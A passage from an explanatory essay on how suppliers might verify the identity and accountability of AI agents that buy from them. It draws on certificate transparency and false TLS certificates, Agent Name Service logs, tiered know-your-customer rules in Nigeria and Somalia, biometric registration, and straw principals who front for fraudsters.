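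The news site iTnews counted 32 unauthorized certificates by comparing public logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. Within each country's domain, the attackers obtained most of the unauthorized certificates in about 90 minutes. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* used the logs to date the certificates for Google's domains.

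| False certificates | Issued | Revoked or reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar's Google certificate, before public logs | 10 July 2011 | 29 August 2011 | 50 days |
| Google domains in Ghana | 22 September 2026 | 26 September 2026 | 4 days |
| Google domains in Sierra Leone (Let's Encrypt) | 25 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 6 days |
| Google domains in American Samoa | 27 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 4 days |
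| Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 | from February 2024 | about September 2025 | up to 18 months or so |

Google has not explained how it first learned of the hijacks, so the logs may not have been what alerted it. They did reveal other victims, including several large brands. *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google still could not guarantee it had found every affected domain. A log shows that someone obtained a certificate for a shop in Freetown, but only the shop knows whether it requested one.

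The last row of the table shows what happens when the owner misses an entry. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how the Croatian issuer Fina made twelve certificates for that address without permission. Outsiders alerted Cloudflare about a year and a half after Fina issued the first one. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates* reports that the certificates also named test domains such as test1.hr. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them, and among the main root lists only Microsoft's included Fina. The pump trader would also have to watch for false entries, with far less expertise than Cloudflare.

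Nothing in this system prevents an issuer from signing a false certificate. Unmitigated Risk's *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?* emphasises how much of the web's protection depends on logs and a small community of people who read them closely.

### Restricting what an issuer can sign

Browser makers can limit an issuer to certain names. The certificate that authorizes the issuer may state that it can sign only for domains ending in .hr, for example, and browsers will then reject anything else it signs. A browser can also impose the limit itself. In 2014, after an Indian government issuer signed false certificates for Google domains, Google changed Chrome to accept only a short list of Indian domains from the authority above that issuer. These limits protect everyone outside the permitted names but not the people inside them, and they don't suit a commercial issuer with customers all over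 the world.

A domain owner can list the issuers it permits in a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in DNS. Issuers have to check this record before signing, and Google advised domain owners to publish strict ones after the September hijacks. A CAA record stops an honest issuer from being tricked into serving an attacker. A hostile issuer or anyone using a stolen key can ignore the record, because browsers don't check it. A hijacker who controls the domain's DNS can also rewrite it.

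Issuers must now also repeat their domain checks from several places on the internet. An attacker who diverts traffic near one data centre can fool a check made from there, but probably not checks made from other continents. Repeating the check doesn't help when attackers change the authoritative records, as they did in the September hijacks, because every location then receives the same false answer.

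Google (2025) is also having issuers phase out weaker ways of proving control of a domain, with the full benefit due by March 2028.

### Revocation and shorter lifetimes

DigiNotar's status server could not flag a certificate that was missing from the company's records. From 1 September 2011, Fox-IT had the server answer "revoked" for every serial number not in those records. But many browsers accepted a certificate if they got no answer, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the status request. When a browser checks a certificate with its issuer, the issuer also learns who is visiting which site. Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims in Iran only because DigiNotar's server had recorded their IP addresses.

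Chrome avoids both problems by downloading a list of important revoked certificates in the background. Google used this list to block the certificates from the September hijacks, but the list does not reliably protect users of other browsers.

Other software may be harder to reach, as a failure at the Indian issuer eMudhra showed in October 2026. A private key should be a number hundreds of digits long that nobody can guess, but eMudhra's included 4, 56 and 115, according to *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that anyone could work out the keys of eight of eMudhra's signing certificates in under a second and then sign certificates for any website.

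To get such certificates accepted by browsers that require logging, an attacker would at least have had to publish them in public logs, but many other programs don't check those logs. The maintainers of the programming language Go had to add their own list of the eight blocked keys, according to Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* warned that billions of older devices and software installations might remain vulnerable.

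Removing an issuer's root can also cut users off from legitimate websites. After Mozilla removed an eMudhra root, users reported that two Indian government websites, including the one where small businesses register, no longer loaded in Firefox (records attached to Mozilla's *eMudhra*, 2026).

This matters for agents because most of them connect to suppliers through ordinary programs rather than browsers. Adding log checks to those programs and maintaining them takes work. DigiCert's *Use only current Google-provided Certificate Transparency Enforcement Libraries* (2026) warns that third-party tools for checking logs in Android apps will stop working because Google is changing how it publishes its list of logs.

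A short lifetime limits the damage from a false certificate even if no revocation notice arrives. Until March 2026, web certificates could last up to 398 days. The maximum is now 200 days, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to Unmitigated Risk. Let's Encrypt already issues certificates for IP addresses that last about six days. With a similar lifetime, each of Fina's false certificates would have expired within days.

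The benefit depends on how many relying parties hear about a revocation. Let *D* be the days until the issuer revokes a false certificate, *L* its lifetime in days, and *r* the share of relying parties whose software learns of the revocation at once. If the others accept it until it expires, the average exposure is

*r* × min(*D*, *L*) + (1 − *r*) × *L*

Suppose revocation takes four days, as for the Ghanaian certificates, and reaches 80% of relying parties.

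| Maximum lifetime | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| 398 days | 83 days |
| 200 days | 43 days |
| 47 days | 13 days |
| 6 days | 4 days |

Almost all the improvement goes to the 20% who never hear of the revocation.

Shorter certificate lifetimes would have given only limited protection against DigiNotar's intruder. His Google certificate was valid for two years. Under a 47-day limit, it would have expired on 26 August, after more than three weeks of interception and only three days before DigiNotar revoked it. A six-day certificate would have expired before the mass attack began, but he could have issued another for as long as he controlled the servers. A short lifetime therefore works best once the attacker can no longer issue certificates.

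### Who would notice a false person or company

Suppose every issuer of agent credentials had to put them in a public log, and suppliers refused any credential that wasn't there. Logging could work as it does for web certificates only if someone recognised the false entries. Domain names are well suited to this because each has a single rightful owner, who knows which certificates it requested and has a reason to object to the others.

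Some false entries in a log of people and companies would have such an owner, and others would not.

| False or misleading entry | Who could recognise it | Would that person object? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's agent under an existing company's name | The company | Yes, if it watches the log |
| A citizen's identity that an official sold to a stranger | The citizen | Yes, but the citizen may never have heard of the log |
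| A dead person's identity | Relatives, or an office with death records | Perhaps, if they have a reason to look |
| An invented person or company | Nobody outside the fraud | No |
| A real person who agreed to front for someone else | The front | No, since he is taking part |

When an issuer certifies an invented person, there is no real person to complain that their identity was misused. A Russian officer carried a genuine passport in the false name "Alexander Petrov", and a log entry for it would have looked like any other. People or companies that willingly act as fronts are no easier to find, and criminals have exploited this to obtain certificates for signing software through front companies.

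Logs could still expose some invented identities that were backdated. Bellingcat needed leaked databases to show that the passport of "Vadim Sokolov", the suspect in the Berlin murder, was dated 2015 but created later. If Russia had logged its passports publicly, anyone could have seen that this one was missing from the earlier tree. A supplier that trusts only companies registered before a coup could use a log in the same way, because the new government could not add backdated entries without changing roots that outsiders had already saved.

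Outsiders could also notice if a small register added 5,000 companies in one night. The log would not stop a patient hostile issuer, but to avoid these mistakes, the issuer would have to log false people among real ones years before it needed them.

Someone also has to enforce logging. Browser makers do this on the web, so an unlogged web certificate is nearly useless. No comparable group controls suppliers' software. If half of all suppliers accepted unlogged credentials, a bad issuer could keep its false credentials out of the log and use them with those suppliers.

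### What Agent Name Service's log can catch

Agent Name Service (ANS) registers agents under domain names, so each name in its public log has a rightful owner who can watch for false entries. In the draft specification *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a body called the Registration Authority checks that whoever registers an agent controls its domain. Each agent gets two certificates, one from an ordinary web issuer for its domain name and one from a private issuer for the name of that particular version of the agent. The authority logs the registration and later changes, such as revocations.

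If a thief breaks into the trader's DNS account and registers version 2.0.0 of `orders.trader.example`, the registration appears in the log under the trader's own domain. A trader who watches the log can see that it never released this version, get it revoked and warn its suppliers. The log would also have been useful in the September hijacks. The Registration Authority would probably have accepted the attackers' false DNS records, but the real owners could have found the new agents in the log.

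The log also holds a hash of the description that the agent's operator submits at registration. If the operator later denies advertising that the agent could place orders on credit, a supplier that kept the description can hash it and compare the result with the logged hash.

A swindler who buys `trader-pumps.example` and registers an agent there creates an accurate entry, because he does control that domain. The trader might notice the similar name, but its complaint would be about its brand, not a false registration. If the swindler invents a company with an unfamiliar name, nobody has a reason to complain. The earlier text of the draft on a mirror site, *ANS v2* (2026), provides for a service that would score agents using the log and outside signals, but a new swindler has no bad history to score.

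GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a test version that extends the chain from the domain to GoDaddy's customer. Domain sellers often have billing details that could help trace a fraudster. But that evidence would come from one company's private records, and no one could use the public log to check it.

### Hiding names in a log

A public log of individuals would let employers, thieves and governments see who uses agents. Companies would lose less privacy because many registers already publish their names, although a sole trader's company may be registered at their home address.

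Hashing the names does not solve this. If the log publishes a hash of each person's name and date of birth, anyone who knows a name can use a computer to try all of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in the past century in a fraction of a second. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents guessing, but it also prevents victims from finding false entries in their names, because they have never seen the random numbers those entries contain.

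*GoDaddy and HOL Hashgraph Online propose open standards*, a press release about additions to ANS, suggests publishing only the log's root at regular intervals and keeping the entries elsewhere. This makes it hard for the log's operator to rewrite its history or show different trees to different people. But an outsider who sees only the root cannot look for false entries. HOL's *HCS-27 Standard*, which specifies these published roots, excludes the rules on naming, disputes and issuing from its scope.

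The messaging services WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage offer a better model. They log each user's keys without publishing a list of users. The operator uses its own secret key to turn each user's identifier into a position in the tree, and it can prove to a user that a position is hers without revealing that secret key. She can then see every key recorded for her, including any she didn't create. Outsiders can see the positions but can't connect them to names.

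For agents, such a log would let a South African whose identity an official had sold discover the credential in her name. But the operator would know every name in the log, so users would have to trust it. The operator would also have to confirm that the person asking about an entry was the person named in it, which is harder for a legal identity than for a phone number, where a text message is enough. If the operator relied on passports from the same corrupt office, the impostor could pass the check with his false passport, while a victim without papers could not. The log also wouldn't help expose credentials issued to invented people, because there would be no real person to notice them.

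### Which limits suit agent credentials

Restricting the names each issuer can vouch for carries over to AI agents better than the logs do. A supplier's software could accept statements about Kenyan companies only from issuers entitled to vouch for them, just as a border system accepts a French passport only if it is signed with France's key. A corrupt register elsewhere could still invent companies of its own, but it couldn't invent a branch of the pump manufacturer's best customer. The restriction has to be part of the design from the start, because it is hard to take worldwide powers away from issuers once they have customers everywhere.

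A company could also use its official entry to name the issuers allowed to vouch for its agents. Like CAA records, this would help when someone deceives an honest issuer. If suppliers also checked the entry, a hostile issuer could not bypass the restriction by ignoring it. This would not stop a company that was fake from the start, because it would name an issuer that suited it.

Short lifetimes are more dangerous for legal identities than for domain names. Web certificates are easy to renew every few weeks because the domain check is automatic. If the trader's register had to confirm the company again every 47 days, a clerk could demand a bribe each time, and a register with a year's backlog could put honest companies out of business. Under the new web rules, by 2029 an issuer will have to repeat its domain check after 10 days but may reuse its check of an organisation's legal identity for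 398 days.

Agent credentials could be split in the same way. The company's identity credential might last a year, while the agent's permission to use it lasted a day and the company's own software renewed it. If a thief copied the agent's key, the company could stop renewing that permission without involving the register. This would protect the supplier from the stolen key within a day, but for up to a year the supplier might still accept a company that the register should never have approved.

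## Identifying customers where official records are missing

Transparency logs and short-lived credentials don't help a trader whose district has no working register, because there is no credential to log or renew. Banks and money-transfer firms have served such customers for decades, under laws that penalize them for not knowing who their customers are.

### What a bank has to find out

Most countries base these laws on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. FATF's Caribbean sister body gives the text of the main KYC standard in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. A bank has four duties:

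1. Identify the customer and verify the identity from "reliable, independent source documents, data or information".
2. Find the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and take reasonable steps to verify that person's identity too.
3. Understand what the customer wants the account for.
4. Keep checking whether the transactions fit what the bank knows about the customer.

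The first duty does not require the source to be a government, so other evidence may be acceptable. The second exists because a company may be a shell. The fourth lets a bank that knows little about a customer at the start learn more from activity on the account.

Under FATF's risk-based approach, banks make stricter checks where the risk of money laundering is higher and may make simpler ones where it is lower, unless they suspect a crime. Many banks avoided the simpler checks because a regulator could fine them for serving a launderer, while they faced no fine for turning away a market seller.

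FATF tried to correct this in 2025. In February it amended its standards so that countries should "allow and encourage" simplified measures where risks are lower, which had previously been optional. In June it issued new guidance on financial inclusion. FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said of people without accounts that "in the majority of cases, these people are not higher risk". The guidance includes an example from Singapore, where banks offer limited accounts to people who do pose a higher risk, such as those convicted of serious financial crimes. These accounts cover basic banking needs, and the banks monitor them more closely.

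FATF's *Guidance on Digital Identity* (2020) applies the same approach to electronic credentials. A bank should first establish how much assurance an identity system provides, given its technology and how its operators run it, and then decide whether that is enough for the risk. Weak evidence may therefore be acceptable for a small account but not for a large one.

### Nigeria's three tiers

In January 2013, Nigeria's banking rules introduced a low-value account that a customer could open with basic details and a passport photograph (Central Bank of Nigeria, 2013). The rules capped each deposit at 20,000 naira and the balance at 200,000 naira. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular to Banks and Other Financial Institutions* (2016) raised these limits. The table combines the 2016 limits with the evidence listed in Mondaq's *Should in person or banking hall verification still be mandatory*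 and the 2017 mobile-money limits reported by the newspaper Vanguard.

| Tier | Evidence | Largest single deposit | Largest balance | Mobile money per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone number and photograph | ₦50,000 | ₦300,000 | ₦50,000 |
| 2 | Identity document and address check | ₦100,000 | ₦500,000 | ₦200,000 |
| 3 | Full verification at a branch | No set limit | No set limit | ₦5 million |

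A fraudster who opens a Tier 1 account in a false name can use it only for small sums, so the bank can accept a higher share of false identities in Tier 1 than in Tier 3.

Nigeria has since stopped letting people open accounts without an official number. In 2017 the holder of a Tier 1 mobile wallet did not need a Bank Verification Number, which links a customer's accounts to fingerprints and a photograph. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on Tier 1 Wallets and Accounts* (2023) made either that number or a national identification number compulsory for every account. From 1 March 2024, banks had to freeze existing Tier 1 accounts that had neither, even if they held money. The central bank issued the circular nine months after FATF put Nigeria on its list of countries under increased monitoring, although its stated reasons were financial stability and stronger KYC.

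If a customer has no number, the bank itself may enrol him for a Bank Verification Number, so it acts as an issuer where the state has not reached him. But if his details differ from those in the database, even by a misspelt name, the bank must stop opening the account until he has corrected the record. This now applies even to the account tier that Nigeria created for people with inadequate identity documents.

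### How Somali money-transfer firms lost their banks

After Somalia's central government collapsed, money-transfer firms provided many of the services that banks provide elsewhere. For example, a nurse in London might pay £100 to a firm, which messages its office in Mogadishu to pay her mother in dollars the same day. The firm later settles its debts to its Somali offices in bulk, usually by bank transfer through Dubai. The firm needs a bank account even when the recipient has never had one.

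In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer businesses in Britain that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia, which won a temporary injunction that November. Dahabshiil and Barclays settled in April 2014, and the account closed later that year. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled an estimated 60 to 80% of transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of its Somali money-transfer firms after its regulator found fault with the bank's controls.

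The banks could identify the firms but not the people sending or receiving the money, and Somali recipients often had no identity documents. American banks earned modest fees from the firms' accounts and risked enormous fines. In December 2012, HSBC had agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that let Mexican drug money through. It was cheaper for a bank to close all such accounts than to find out which firms were careful.

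Before most of the closures, Orozco and Yansura (2013) surveyed Somali recipients for *Keeping the Lifeline Open*. About a third said they could not afford basic food if the money stopped. This is evidence of dependence, since they were predicting the effects of a complete stop, which never came.

*Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives the best account of what happened to the money. The office interviewed twelve money-transfer firms serving Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal. All twelve had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions on them in the previous ten years, and nine had turned to channels outside the banks, such as cash couriers. Some firms serving Somalia carried cash across borders. Yet people who sent money reported no major difficulty. Estimates of the total reaching Somalia, about $1.3 billion to $1.4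 billion a year at the time, are too rough to show whether the closures reduced it.

The remittance trade survived the closures. The International Trade Administration's *Somalia Country Commercial Guide* cites a 2023 household survey in which 20.7% of Somali households received remittances. Money-transfer firms were still the most common channel, at 55.4%, followed by mobile money at 41.5%. The closures seem to have harmed oversight more than the flow of money, because banks can check transfers for signs of crime but nobody checks cash carried in suitcases. If suppliers had refused all agents from a marketplace that couldn't name its users, some of those agents might also have moved to channels where nobody kept records.

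### FATF's country lists

Banks also judge customers by country, partly by consulting FATF's lists. A country on the "grey list" has committed to fix "strategic deficiencies" in its controls by agreed deadlines, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Another, much shorter list covers the most serious cases, such as North Korea, for which FATF (2026) calls on other countries to act to protect the financial system.

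Two studies have measured the effect of the grey list. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send one another payment instructions. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

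The second figure is very large, and the list may not have caused all of it. Countries enter the list because their institutions are weak, and investors may be leaving for the same reason. The 10% is easier to believe because payment records are closer to the decisions banks make. Both estimates include honest businesses that did nothing to cause the listing.

Listing puts pressure on governments to reform. Nigeria, for example, left the grey list in October 2025 after completing its agreed reforms. But FATF assesses a country's defences against money laundering as a whole, so a pump manufacturer can't rely on the list to judge a company register.

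### Letters and home visits

Somalia responded to the banks' doubts by issuing rules for identifying people who had no papers. The Central Bank of Somalia's *Regulations for Money Transfer Businesses on Customer Registration, 2016* sort evidence of identity into three categories. Category A includes passports, driving licences, vehicle papers and a documented visit by the firm to the customer's home. Category B includes letters from a village head, customary authority, judge or local government office. Category C includes utility receipts and letters from an employer or a respected businessman.

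| Amount sent or received | Verification |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 at a time and $200 a month | None, if the firm sees no sign of higher risk |
| Up to $500 at a time or in a month | A, plus proof of address from C; or two from B; or one from B and two from C |
| Above $500 | A, plus proof of address from B |

Even in the lowest tier, the firm must record the customer's name, telephone number, occupation, mother's full name and any nickname. Many Somalis share the same few names, so a mother's name and a nickname help the firm tell customers apart.

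The writer of a letter has to know the customer, say for how long, confirm the customer's address and occupation, and give a telephone number. The firm can therefore call the writer, such as a village head, and can stop accepting that person's letters if a customer's identity turns out to be false.

The home visit is the most useful of these options for a trader without a register entry, because it lets somebody with no documents reach the top tier if the firm will pay for the trip. A firm can also verify a company by visiting its premises instead of inspecting its registration letter, as long as the company's transactions stay within $10,000 a month. The firm must still verify the company's beneficial owner.

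Rich countries do something similar. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which US federal agencies follow, distinguish two roles. An "applicant reference" is someone who knows the applicant and vouches for them, as the village head does. A "trusted referee" is a trained person who works for the identity provider, the relying party or a third party, and decides what to do when an applicant can't meet the normal requirements, for example because they recently changed their name or lack a document.

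A provider that offers several routes must design them to give comparable assurance overall, so a letter is not supposed to be an easy way around the passport check. But the guidelines have limits for people outside every register, because providers must collect a government identifier, such as a passport or social security number. The final text also dropped an obligation to support trusted referees, according to NIST's slides on the revision. Providers must still handle exceptions, but they can choose how.

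Neither set of rules comes with published figures on how many people lied in their letters. A village head may vouch for a relative or take money for a signature, as a passport clerk might.

### Refugee registration and biometrics

Refugees can seldom ask the government they fled to confirm their names. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, registers many of them itself or with the host government, usually after an interview, and issues a document with a photograph and a number. Under FATF's 2020 guidance, an international organisation with the right mandate can provide a refugee's proof of identity, but whether a bank may rely on it depends on national law. FATF also describes an online process by which the Swedish Migration Agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity to a bank.

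A refugee may give a false name at registration, and often nobody can check it. Registration still makes it possible to confirm later that someone is the person who registered, especially when it includes biometrics (body measurements such as fingerprints or iris patterns). For years, refugees in Jordan have collected cash aid by looking into an iris camera on a bank's cash machine. The machine only has to confirm that the person is the one UNHCR registered.

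Biometrics can also stop one person enrolling under two names, because the system compares each newcomer with everyone already in it. The more records it holds, the more likely a false match becomes. If the chance of wrongly matching two different people is one in a billion, a newcomer compared with 15 million records has about a 1.5% chance of a false match. Someone has to examine each match by hand, or honest applicants will be mistaken for cheats.

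### Somalia's national identity card

Somalia is now replacing its letters with biometric identity cards. Its National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA) has issued the cards since September 2023, according to TRT Afrika's *Somalia makes national ID cards mandatory for banking transactions* (2025). Since 1 September 2025, the central bank has required the card for opening accounts, moving money and applying for loans. Biometric Update's *Somalia makes national digital ID mandatory for banking transactions from Sept 1* reports that the rule began in the Benadir region, around the capital, with the rest of the country to follow.

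The government had a strong reason to do this. The state news agency SONNA attributes Somalia's inconsistent enforcement of its anti-laundering laws mainly to the lack of a national identity system. Some years earlier, the World Bank had warned that people could easily open several mobile money accounts without identification, as Goobjoog News reported in *Lack of mobile money regulation exposes Somali economy to macroeconomic effects*. The Central Bank of Somalia's *Mobile Money Regulation 2019* (2019) then required providers to establish each customer's true identity and set limits according to risk, but providers could hardly verify identities without reliable documents.

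Somalia aims to register 15 million people for its national ID within four years, with World Bank support, according to Tech Labari's *Somalia to Require Digital National ID for Bank Account Services Starting September*. Macdonald (2026), in *Somalia plans unified digital government platform built around national ID*, reports that the government wants to connect its public services to the card by March 2027.

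It is still unknown whether Somali firms now identify customers well. FATF's regional body adopted a report on Somalia on 7 May 2025, and *MENAFATF Adopts Somalia's Technical Compliance Report*, from Somalia's own Financial Reporting Center, calls it a sign of notable progress. But security and political conditions prevented assessors from making their planned visit, according to *Somalia's AML/CFT Journey*, an opinion article from Dawan Africa. They instead assessed technical compliance, which covers a country's laws and institutions but not how well they work.

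A compulsory card also gives one issuer control over who may bank. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, and Puntland withdrew its recognition of the federal government in 2024. When two federal agencies tightened the identity rules in mid-2026, WardheerNews' *Federal Government Tightens National ID Rules* (2026) pointed out that this raised new questions for both regions. Under the 2016 rules, a customer there could use a letter from a village head. If the card becomes the only accepted evidence, he will depend on an authority that his local government may reject. Somalia would do better to keep accepting the letters as an alternative, with lower limits, at least until the card reaches most of the country.

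### Afghan records after August 2021

Afghanistan is a warning that a new identity system may have uses its builders did not intend. Before the Taliban took power, the United States and other donors had paid for several large databases there. *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* (Guo and Noori, 2021), in MIT Technology Review, describes one of them, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which held about half a million records on soldiers and police. It was meant to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist.

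Each record had at least forty fields, including the names of relatives, a number that led to the recruit's biometric file, and the two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit. Somalia's village heads vouch for people in the same way. Under the new rulers, the record could put the elders in danger as well as the recruit.

How much the Taliban could open or use is uncertain. In *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022), Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban had taken fingerprints and iris scans from a former military commander in detention, but it could not establish how far they used the old databases to find people. In 2022 German researchers bought one of the American military scanners on eBay for $68. Its memory card held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

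Unlike a leaked key, leaked fingerprints cannot be replaced, so an agency that enrols people in a fragile state should assume that somebody else may one day hold its files. It can keep the names of referees apart from the biometric records, and delete them once they are no longer needed. Somalia's rules, by contrast, require money-transfer firms to keep customer records for at least five years after the relationship ends, so that investigators can trace the money.

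### A new trader's agent

The pump manufacturer could borrow the tiers. Suppose a different trader, with no register entry, sends an agent to place orders. The manufacturer might set these limits:

| Stage | Evidence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cryptographic key and a working telephone number | Ask for quotations and place prepaid orders that either side can cancel before dispatch |
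| 2 | Letters from two people whom the manufacturer has telephoned | Order two pumps at a time on credit |
| 3 | Three credit orders paid on time, a month or more apart | Order ten pumps at a time on credit |
| 4 | A documented visit to the trader's premises, or a reliable register entry | Order forty pumps at a time on credit |

Stage 1 carries almost no risk for the manufacturer, which is paid before the pumps leave. Cancellation protects the trader too if the agent misreads an instruction or a thief uses the agent's key.

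At stage 2 the manufacturer starts to learn who pays. On the earlier figures, it earns $100 on each paid pump and loses $400 on each unpaid one, so it earns $200 or loses $800 on a two-pump order. Suppose that 100 traders reach this stage, that 40 are swindlers, and that half of the swindlers vanish with the goods at each opportunity.

| Credit order | Swindlers among those left | Vanish this time | Manufacturer's result |
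|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 of 100 | 20 | $0 |
| Second | 20 of 80 | 10 | $6,000 gain |
| Third | 10 of 70 | 5 | $9,000 gain |

Five of the remaining 65 traders are then swindlers, or about 8%, well under the 20% that the manufacturer can tolerate. If the manufacturer had offered each of the 100 traders forty pumps at the start and every swindler had taken them, it would have lost $400,000 after counting the profit from the honest traders.

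These results depend on the swindlers being impatient. Suppose instead that all 40 pay for three small orders and wait for the higher limit. The manufacturer earns $60,000 on the small orders. At stage 3 the swindlers take ten pumps each, which costs $160,000, while the 60 honest traders bring in another $60,000. The manufacturer is then $40,000 down, and one more ten-pump order from each honest trader would put it ahead. If three small payments had earned a forty-pump limit, it would be $340,000 down. A record of payment can justify a modest increase in the limit, but the manufacturer should want better evidence of identity before granting a large one.

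An agent needs stricter timing than a human customer because it could place and pay for three tiny orders in a minute. The manufacturer should therefore consider how many months the agent has been buying, as well as how many payments it has made. It should also monitor how the agent behaves, as FATF's fourth duty requires of banks. If an agent that has bought two pumps each spring asks for ten at midnight, for delivery to a new address, the manufacturer can phone the trader before shipping anything.

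### Many accounts, bought histories and poor customers

A swindler can avoid a low limit by running many agents. Fifty agents with two pumps each would cost the manufacturer $40,000. Nigeria deals with this by having banks tag every account with the customer's identity number in one industry database. This requires customers to have a number, so it brings back the dependence on an issuer that the lowest tier was meant to avoid. Non-state methods can also show that each agent has a different person behind it.

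The manufacturer can make the trick harder by applying one limit to all agents that share, for example, a delivery address or a referee. If one referee's letters can support no more than ten pumps on credit at any time, the swindler's fifty agents need twenty referees instead of two. An honest village head with many pump traders would reach the same limit, and the manufacturer would have to raise it for him once enough of those traders had paid.

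A trader who is leaving the business can also sell his history, handing over the key, the telephone and the good record together, and the manufacturer may not notice. The account's limit restricts what a buyer can gain. An account that lets a swindler take ten pumps, at $500 each, is worth less than $5,000 to him, so a trader who expects to earn more than that from the relationship has no reason to sell. Inventing a history costs less than buying one, since two agents with the same owner can trade with each other as often as they like. The manufacturer should therefore give weight only to payments made to suppliers it knows, because those suppliers had their own goods at risk.

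The objection on behalf of poor customers is harder to answer. Nigeria's Tier 1 balance limit was worth about $1,000 when the central bank set it in 2016, and about $200 at 2025 exchange rates. Inflation made the account less useful without anyone deciding that it should. Regulators can tie the limits to prices and publish how many customers move up from the lowest tier each year.

A firm has little financial reason to do further checks on customers who buy very little. Moving a busy trader from ten pumps to forty adds $3,000 of profit to each full order, so the manufacturer would gladly pay a local mechanic $50 to visit the premises. A farmer who buys one pump every few years brings in $100 of profit each time. He may be just as honest, but the visit would use up half of that profit, so he will probably have to keep paying in advance.

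## When the verified name is not the person responsible

The pump manufacturer can learn who a trader is from a reliable register entry or a visit to the premises. A swindler can pass both checks by persuading someone else to be the trader. Suppose he pays a mechanic $500 to set up a company. The mechanic shows the clerk his own passport, and the register correctly records him as director and owner. The mechanic then signs a mandate for an agent that takes its instructions from the swindler. The agent orders forty pumps on credit, a lorry takes them away, and nobody pays. The manufacturer can trace the agent to the mechanic in minutes, but the mechanic has neither the pumps nor the $20,000 they cost, and he may not know the swindler's real name.

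The mechanic is a straw principal, a real and correctly verified person or company that fronts for someone else. The four claims that a passport makes are all true here: the credential is authentic, its details are true, the agent holds the matching key, and the mechanic is not hiding an earlier identity. But none of those claims concerns control, meaning who instructs the agent and who keeps the proceeds, so stronger signatures, public logs and more careful clerks don't help.

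Acting for someone else is not suspicious in itself. A purchasing clerk orders pumps for an employer, and a daughter may run her elderly father's account. Many countries also allow nominee directors, professionals who lend their names to companies, sometimes hundreds at once. A stand-in becomes a straw principal when relying parties believe he is in charge and he conceals who really is.

A relying party that counts only false credentials will underestimate its risk. If *q* is the share of an issuer's credentials that are false, and *t* is the share of the true ones that belong to fronts, then

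bad share = *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*

In the earlier example, about 0.05% of the careful office's credentials were false. If fronts held 2% of the true ones, about 2% of all its credentials would be bad. That is well within the manufacturer's 20% limit but above the lender's 1%. Better identity checks reduce *q* but not *t*. They may even raise *t*, because swindlers who can no longer get credentials for invented people have more reason to hire real people as fronts.

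### How one front can serve a thousand agents

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, examine this problem in China's national identity layer for agents. Several of them work for bodies that run parts of the system, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They point out that a "definite" principal is not always the responsible one, because tracing may correctly lead to a straw person who is standing in for someone else.

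An instigator may recruit, pay or coerce a real person to go through the identity check, or may steal that person's identity. With theft, the issuer vouches for someone who never took part. In the other cases, the named person takes the check. A paid front has weighed the money against the risk, a coerced one may be afraid of a relative or an employer, and a deceived one may believe he has found a job as a foreign firm's local representative.

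In the Chinese system, a person passes a facial check once, including a test that a live person is in front of the camera. To add an agent, the person registers its public key, and the system issues a credential without another check. As He and colleagues acknowledge, someone fronting for another person therefore has to pass only once to link any number of agents. Sub-agents can share the key of the agent that created them, so they don't even need to be registered. A signature from that key then shows only that one of the agents sharing it acted.

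Let *F* be what the instigator pays to get a front through the check, *c* the cost of linking one agent, and *n* the number of agents. The cost per agent is

*F*/*n* + *c*

Suppose *F* is $500 and *c* is $1. The table compares checking once with two stricter rules. The first requires the front to repeat the check for every agent, and the front charges the instigator $20 each time. The second lets each person link at most ten agents, so a thousand agents need a hundred fronts.

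| Rule | Cost per agent for 1 agent | For 10 agents | For 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check per person | $501 | $51 | $1.50 |
| A fresh check for each agent | $521 | $71 | $21.50 |
| At most ten agents per person | $501 | $51 | $51 |

The stricter rules would stop someone who needs a thousand agents and expects to make $5 from each, but they would hardly deter the pump swindler, who needs one agent and gets $20,000 worth of goods.

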